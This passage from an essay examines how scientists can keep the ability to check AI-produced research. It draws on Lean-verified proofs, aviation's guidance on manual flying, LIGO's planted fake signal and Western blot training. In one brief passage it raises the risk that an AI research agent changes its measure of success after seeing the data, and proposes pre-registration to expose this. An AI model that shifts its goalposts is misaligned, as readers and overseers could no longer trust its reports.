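Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, including resolving every ambiguity. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

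### Whether reading statements is a smaller skill

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines in Mathlib, while Alpöge's proof takes 17 million. Once experts have checked a statement, anyone can use it. This probably helps explain why the community could certify the Riemann proof in a day, whereas the Yang–Mills committee reported 15 days after OpenAI's announcement.

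People may soon have many more statements to check. The October manuscripts form 372 families of results, and 42% of these have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, people would have about 156 formal statements to read. Some will probably use definitions that no one has vetted before.

It is less clear that people could learn to read statements without ever proving anything. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that formally stated the Riemann hypothesis and proved known theorems about closely related functions. Those proofs help check the definitions, because a bad definition may make a known theorem impossible to prove. The people who made the statement trustworthy therefore did so partly by proving theorems.

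The Erdős problem also supports this view. The missing condition was discovered only when an AI system easily proved the statement. Someone who never attempts proofs has fewer chances to notice that a famous problem has become suspiciously simple. But here an AI system made the attempt, and a person could interpret the result without having found the proof.

Simple tests would also catch some mistakes. A beginner can expose the subtraction problem by trying a = 1 and b = 1. Bastounis and colleagues found checking differences like the extra derivative in the Navier–Stokes code by hand delicate and slow, but GPT-6 Astra found that one in just over three minutes. None of this shows how well mathematicians would read statements if their generation had always left proofs to machines.

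### Proof without understanding

Many mathematicians worry more about understanding than about errors. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to learn anything from the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge himself isn't yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out, and admitted that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state, according to Hindustan Times. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. He wrote that a proof and an understanding of it are now clearly different, and that work on the Riemann hypothesis can begin now that a proof exists. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians have started to use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they can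 explain it properly.

Separating proof checking from understanding partly eases the validator's dilemma. If a kernel checks the steps, mathematicians can lose some of their ability to follow long proofs without letting false theorems through. But they still need mathematical understanding to judge what a theorem is good for. For example, the three mathematicians who showed the limits of OpenAI's method had to know more than whether the code compiled.

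### Why the method doesn't reach empirical claims

A formal proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions are true of the world. Suppose one region adopts a job-training programme and another doesn't. Lean could check that difference-in-differences correctly estimates the programme's effect on employment if employment in both regions would otherwise have changed equally. It couldn't check whether that assumption holds, because that depends on what would actually have happened in the two regions.

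Lean could still have helped the economics student with staggered adoption. Suppose she had tried to prove that her regression always gives an average of the programme's effects. She would have failed, because in the two-region example every effect is positive but the regression gives zero. To get a proof, she would have had to add an assumption, for example that the effects don't grow over time. Seeing that assumption written down might have made her doubt her table, but only if she had thought to state the theorem.

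Most of the other errors in AI-produced science aren't mathematical. No proof can establish that the atoms in one of the A-Lab's powders are ordered, or that officials recorded employment correctly. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a very important milestone but told Mint that it was unlikely to change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match their measurements.

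## Proposals for keeping scientists able to check, and the evidence for them

Outside mathematics, software usually can't settle whether a result is right, so most proposals try to keep people able to judge it. Some aim to train students or keep experts in practice, and others to make people look harder at results they already know how to judge. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these proposals helps scientists catch more errors in AI-produced research. The evidence comes mainly from studies of pilots, doctors, school pupils and journal referees, and from a fake discovery that physicists planted in their own data.

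### Doing some of the work by hand

One proposal is to learn a method by hand before delegating it. Hussein (2026), in *Balance human intuition with machine efficiency in scientific research*, recommends this for laboratory work and gives the example of Western blotting, a test for a particular protein. A researcher separates the proteins in a sample using a gel, transfers them to a membrane, and adds antibodies that stick to the target protein, which then shows up as a band. An air bubble between the gel and the membrane blocks the transfer and leaves a blank patch. A researcher who has ruined a blot this way may recognise the patch, but one who has only run the test on a machine may conclude that the protein wasn't there. Hussein, a biochemist, argues from experience and offers no data.

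The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has adopted a similar principle. Its *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out six statements. The first is that doctors who use AI need basic competence in ordinary endoscopy, and 93% of voters agreed. But the statements are expert opinion, because there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. Mori and colleagues couldn't recommend whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basics.

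Under the curriculum, clinics should also monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI. This could reveal a fall in quality, but a rate recorded while the AI is on reflects the combined performance of the doctor and the machine. To find out how well the doctor performs alone, a clinic would have to turn the AI off for some examinations.

Students could also practise by reproducing published results. A student can check her answer against the published one, but knowing it in advance removes the hardest part of judging a new result, which is not knowing what to expect. A supervisor could withhold the published answer until the student has committed to her own.

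Airlines have spent longer than laboratories trying to keep experts in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. The agency warned that continuous use of the autopilot doesn't reinforce manual skills, and asked airlines to give all pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when the workload is low.

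The FAA's later guidance was more specific. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that crews periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and sometimes whole flights. The captain decides when to do this, considering factors such as weather, traffic and tiredness. The FAA advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them, which suggests that nobody knew how much practice was enough. *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that every pilot, including one who is only monitoring, should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. Few supervisors of AI agents could meet the equivalent standard, which would be full competence in every method their agents use.

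None of this advice is compulsory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practising manual flying on commercial flights, and asks airlines to use recorded flight data to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

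Practising by hand may also preserve the wrong skill. An FAA handout cites a NASA study concluding that cognitive skills, such as navigating and recognising failures, erode quickly without practice. Checking a result is more like recognising a failure than holding an aircraft steady. A scientist who retypes standard code every month may therefore preserve a skill that is less useful for checking than the ability to spot errors.

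Regular practice by hand slows scientists down because AI is so much faster. If an analysis takes one day with AI and ten by hand, a group that does one in every ten by hand needs 19 days instead of 10 to finish ten analyses. A student who practises by hand when her rivals don't will fall behind them. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* suggests that students, scientists and institutions may all feel trapped in an AI arms race. If so, whole departments probably need to make practice by hand a rule.

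### Tools that make the user think first

An easier option is to change how the AI responds. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, suggests that scientists consider whether they need to understand an answer and, if they do, tell the AI to guide them to it with questions instead of giving it.

Mol's example is the Smoluchowski equation, which describes how particles collide and stick together. It calculates how quickly particles of a given size form by adding up the collisions that produce them and multiplying by a half. The AI asks him what he thinks the half is for. A particle of size 3 forms when sizes 1 and 2 collide, but the sum includes both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, so the half corrects for counting each collision twice. Someone who has worked this out might be quicker to spot the similar mistake in Schwartz's C-parameter formula.

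Mol describes his own practice and hasn't tested it. In the Turkish school experiment, the tutor that gave hints prevented most of the harm but didn't improve learning. The method also depends on willpower, since a student with a deadline can switch to a tool that just gives the answer.

A tool could instead ask for the user's answer before showing its own. Suppose the economics student had first had to predict the result from the employment figures. She would have seen that employment rose in both regions after they adopted the programme, so an estimate of zero would have surprised her. This takes only a few minutes, but people can cling to their first guess when the machine is right, which Mori and colleagues call "conservatism bias". They report that there is no established way to eliminate such biases, and that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, has tested training in how to interact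 with AI.

When agents work alone for hours, the timing of human involvement matters too. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) classify 19 systems by the main way people give them feedback. In seven, people mainly comment on the finished work. Emami and colleagues argue that how scientists interact with agents affects whether the scientists develop their own skills.

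The researchers also tested whether an agent would ask for help. When an agent running GPT-5-mini could question its user and was encouraged to seek feedback, it asked one question across ten research tasks. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92, and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Every question got an automatic reply telling the agent to continue, so the lower score doesn't show that human advice does harm. GPT-5-mini is also a small, old model, but the test still suggests that scientists should decide in advance where to step in rather than wait for an agent to ask.

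### Planting errors

Planted errors give people a reason to keep looking, and they measure how well people look. Researchers have used them to test referees and AI reviewers on individual papers. Physicists at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, used a similar method to test a whole collaboration.

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and in 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, agreed to let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none. On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. According to LIGO, the scientists knew the signal might be fake but had to treat it as real. They asked astronomers to look for an afterglow, searched for faults in the instruments, and calculated that random noise would produce such a coincidence about once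 in 7,000 years.

The scientists wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened an envelope on 14 March 2011.

The exercise tested whether hundreds of people could find a signal, interpret it and agree on what it meant. They found it and identified two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major. But according to the envelope, the fake signal was supposed to represent a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky.

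The people who planted the signal had made the mistakes. Their old software used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both, they recovered the right values. So the answer key to a test with planted errors can be wrong, and it may take experts to discover that.

One success is also weak evidence of how often a team would succeed, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. To show that it catches at least 80% of planted errors, a team would have to catch 14 in a row, which a team with a catch rate of exactly 80% would do only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The exercise also tested whether physicists would recognise a convincing signal, but not the more important skill for someone checking an AI agent, which is rejecting a convincing mistake.

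A participant wrote in Nautilus that the exercise "really messed with our minds" and that the team wavered between exhilaration and exhaustion. LIGO ran no blind injections during the first observing run of its upgraded detectors and planned none for later runs.

A laboratory could run a much smaller version. A supervisor might plant an error in one step of an AI-written analysis, ask a student to review it, and tell her the same day where the error was. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before publication. The supervisor would also have to explain what the student missed, because knowing that an analysis may contain an error doesn't teach a student what a bad baseline looks like.

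A single training session probably wouldn't be enough, since in a trial with medical journal reviewers the benefit of training had gone within six months. That trial is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a remedy on scientists, although the papers weren't AI-produced.

### Examining people without AI

Supervisors could also ask students to defend each analysis aloud. They might ask the economics student why region A is a fair comparison in year 3, or what the regression would show if the benefits stopped growing. Another good question is the one Nguyen asked his agent, about what the constant 0.27 stood for. If each defence took half an hour, a supervisor with six students who each finish an analysis every week would need three hours a week.

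Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists must carefully oversee the agents they use, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research. An oral defence would show, before the work is public, whether a student can answer those questions. The results of the school experiment are a reason to add tests taken without AI.

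Tests measure skill more directly than they build it, although a student who expects questions has less reason to copy. They also require examiners who know what to ask, and eventually those examiners will have trained with AI themselves. Experienced scientists would need testing as well, because a doctoral student defends her thesis only once. Pilots have regular proficiency checks, and the FAA wants airlines to use them to reinforce manual flying.

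Some academics prefer to keep AI out of students' work. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, an academic refuses these roles when students use generative AI for their writing. The post argues that supervisors shouldn't be so relieved to stop editing students' work, and acknowledges the objection that the rule is unfair to non-native English speakers. The rule protects practice in writing but not in analysis, since a student could follow it and still have an AI agent run every regression.

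### Rules, credit and jobs

Universities are still working out their rules. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that surveyed American graduate deans in 2025, says institutions have to make important decisions without stable norms. Gross and colleagues searched 146 research-intensive universities and found few policies on dissertations.

Some of the rules require disclosure. UT Austin's *AI Authorship for Graduate Education*, which reviews other universities' guidance, describes a rule that students must tell their committee about any use of generative AI in a thesis or comprehensive examination, but the rule doesn't specify how. The University at Buffalo's *AI Use in Dissertations, Theses and Capstones* leaves the policy to each graduate programme, which must publish it. This makes sense if chemists and historians have different skills to protect. Disclosure can help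 an examiner decide what to ask, but it doesn't give the student any practice.

Penalties mainly address carelessness and may not make authors better at judging research. In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain indisputable evidence that they didn't check AI output, such as invented references. After the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* warns that the rule could also catch scientists who never use AI but copy a citation from another paper without looking it up.

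Universities and funders could also pay for checking directly. If replications counted towards jobs and grants, a student could spend three months repeating someone else's experiment without hurting her career, and she would gain practice while checking the result for the field. Permanent technical staff could keep bench knowledge in a laboratory as students leave, but a laboratory that relies on one technician could lose that knowledge when she retires. No trial of either reform appears to have measured how many errors people catch.

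### Keeping a small group expert

Perhaps only a few people in each field need to be able to check difficult results. The best precedent is crystallography, where software flagged 384 possible changes of symmetry among about 36,000 structures. If one specialist could settle two a day, checking them all would take 192 working days.

That works only if the software flags few structures. If two-thirds of those 36,000 structures needed attention, as Leeman and colleagues found for the A-Lab's full successes, the specialists would have 24,000 cases. At two cases per person per day, that would be a year's work for about 60 people.

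A small group also has to replace members who retire. A field with ten specialists who each work for 30 years needs a new one every three years. Some students have to learn the method by hand before anyone knows which of them will be good at it. A small group may also share blind spots, particularly if its members trained in the same few laboratories.

### The case for letting some skills go

All these proposals take up time that scientists could spend on better automatic checks. If 40 economics students a year each spent two weeks working through staggered adoption by hand, that would take 80 weeks a year. A specialist might need 20 weeks to create simulated datasets with known effects, including programmes whose benefits grow over time. Students everywhere could then test every analysis method on those datasets. If this caught the same errors, it would be a better use of time even in the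 first year.

Automatic checks can also keep up with the volume of AI-produced work, while expert readers probably can't. Aviation and particle physics support this argument too. The FAA and EASA both credit automation with making flying safer, and neither suggests abandoning it to preserve pilots' skills. Particle physicists stopped measuring film by hand without any obvious harm to their results.

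*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that developers use scientific simulations as verifiers when training AI scientists. It also proposes a central repository for registering all AI-generated hypotheses in advance. If an agent had to register how it would measure success, a reader who didn't know how to run the experiment could still see whether the agent had changed the measure after looking at the data.

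A simulation tests only what its writers thought to include, and someone has to keep it up to date, as crystallographers do with checkCIF. Automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of people who need a skill, but if everyone in a field loses it, the field may be unable to improve the checks.

### How a department might choose which skills to keep

Suppose a student in a biology department where robots run Western blots and AI interprets them reports that a drug halves the amount of a protein. The department could list the ways this result might be wrong, then ask whether an easy check would catch each error even if the person checking can't do a blot by hand.

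The department can probably afford to lose the skill of measuring bands. Above a certain brightness, the camera records all bands as equally bright. If the true amounts are 100 and 50 but the camera can't record more than 40, it records both as 40 and the drug appears to have no effect. Software can flag any band that reaches the limit.

Air bubbles are also fairly easy to deal with. A bubble could make a protein seem scarcer than it is, but repeating the blot should expose the problem, because a bubble is unlikely to land in the same place twice. Students may need to do the transfer only a few times to understand what can go wrong.

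A faulty antibody is more dangerous because, if it sticks to the wrong protein, every repeat will show the same misleading band. Testing a sample from cells that lack the target protein can reveal the problem, since any band that remains must come from something else. The result is simple to interpret, but someone has to know that the test is needed. An AI reviewer might suggest it, but until the department knows how reliably AI reviewers do this, every student should learn to ask for it.

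| Skill | How else the department could catch the error | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring bands | Software flags those at the camera's limit | Automate |
| Avoiding air bubbles | Repeat the blot | Practise a few times |
| Questioning the antibody | Test cells without the protein, if someone thinks of it | Teach and examine everyone |
| Repairing a failed method | Ask an experienced person | Keep two permanent staff in practice |

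Suppose the department takes 20 new students a year, and full training by hand takes six weeks each, or 120 weeks in total. If each student instead spent one week at the bench and one week finding faults in old blots, training would take 40 weeks in total, leaving 80 for research or building better checks.

The department could test this plan by randomly assigning half the students to each kind of training. Six months later, it would give them all a mixture of sound and faulty blots to judge without AI. With ten students in each group, the test would detect only a large difference, so several departments would need to combine their results. If students with two weeks' training missed more faulty antibodies, the department would have a reason to restore some of the practice it had cut.
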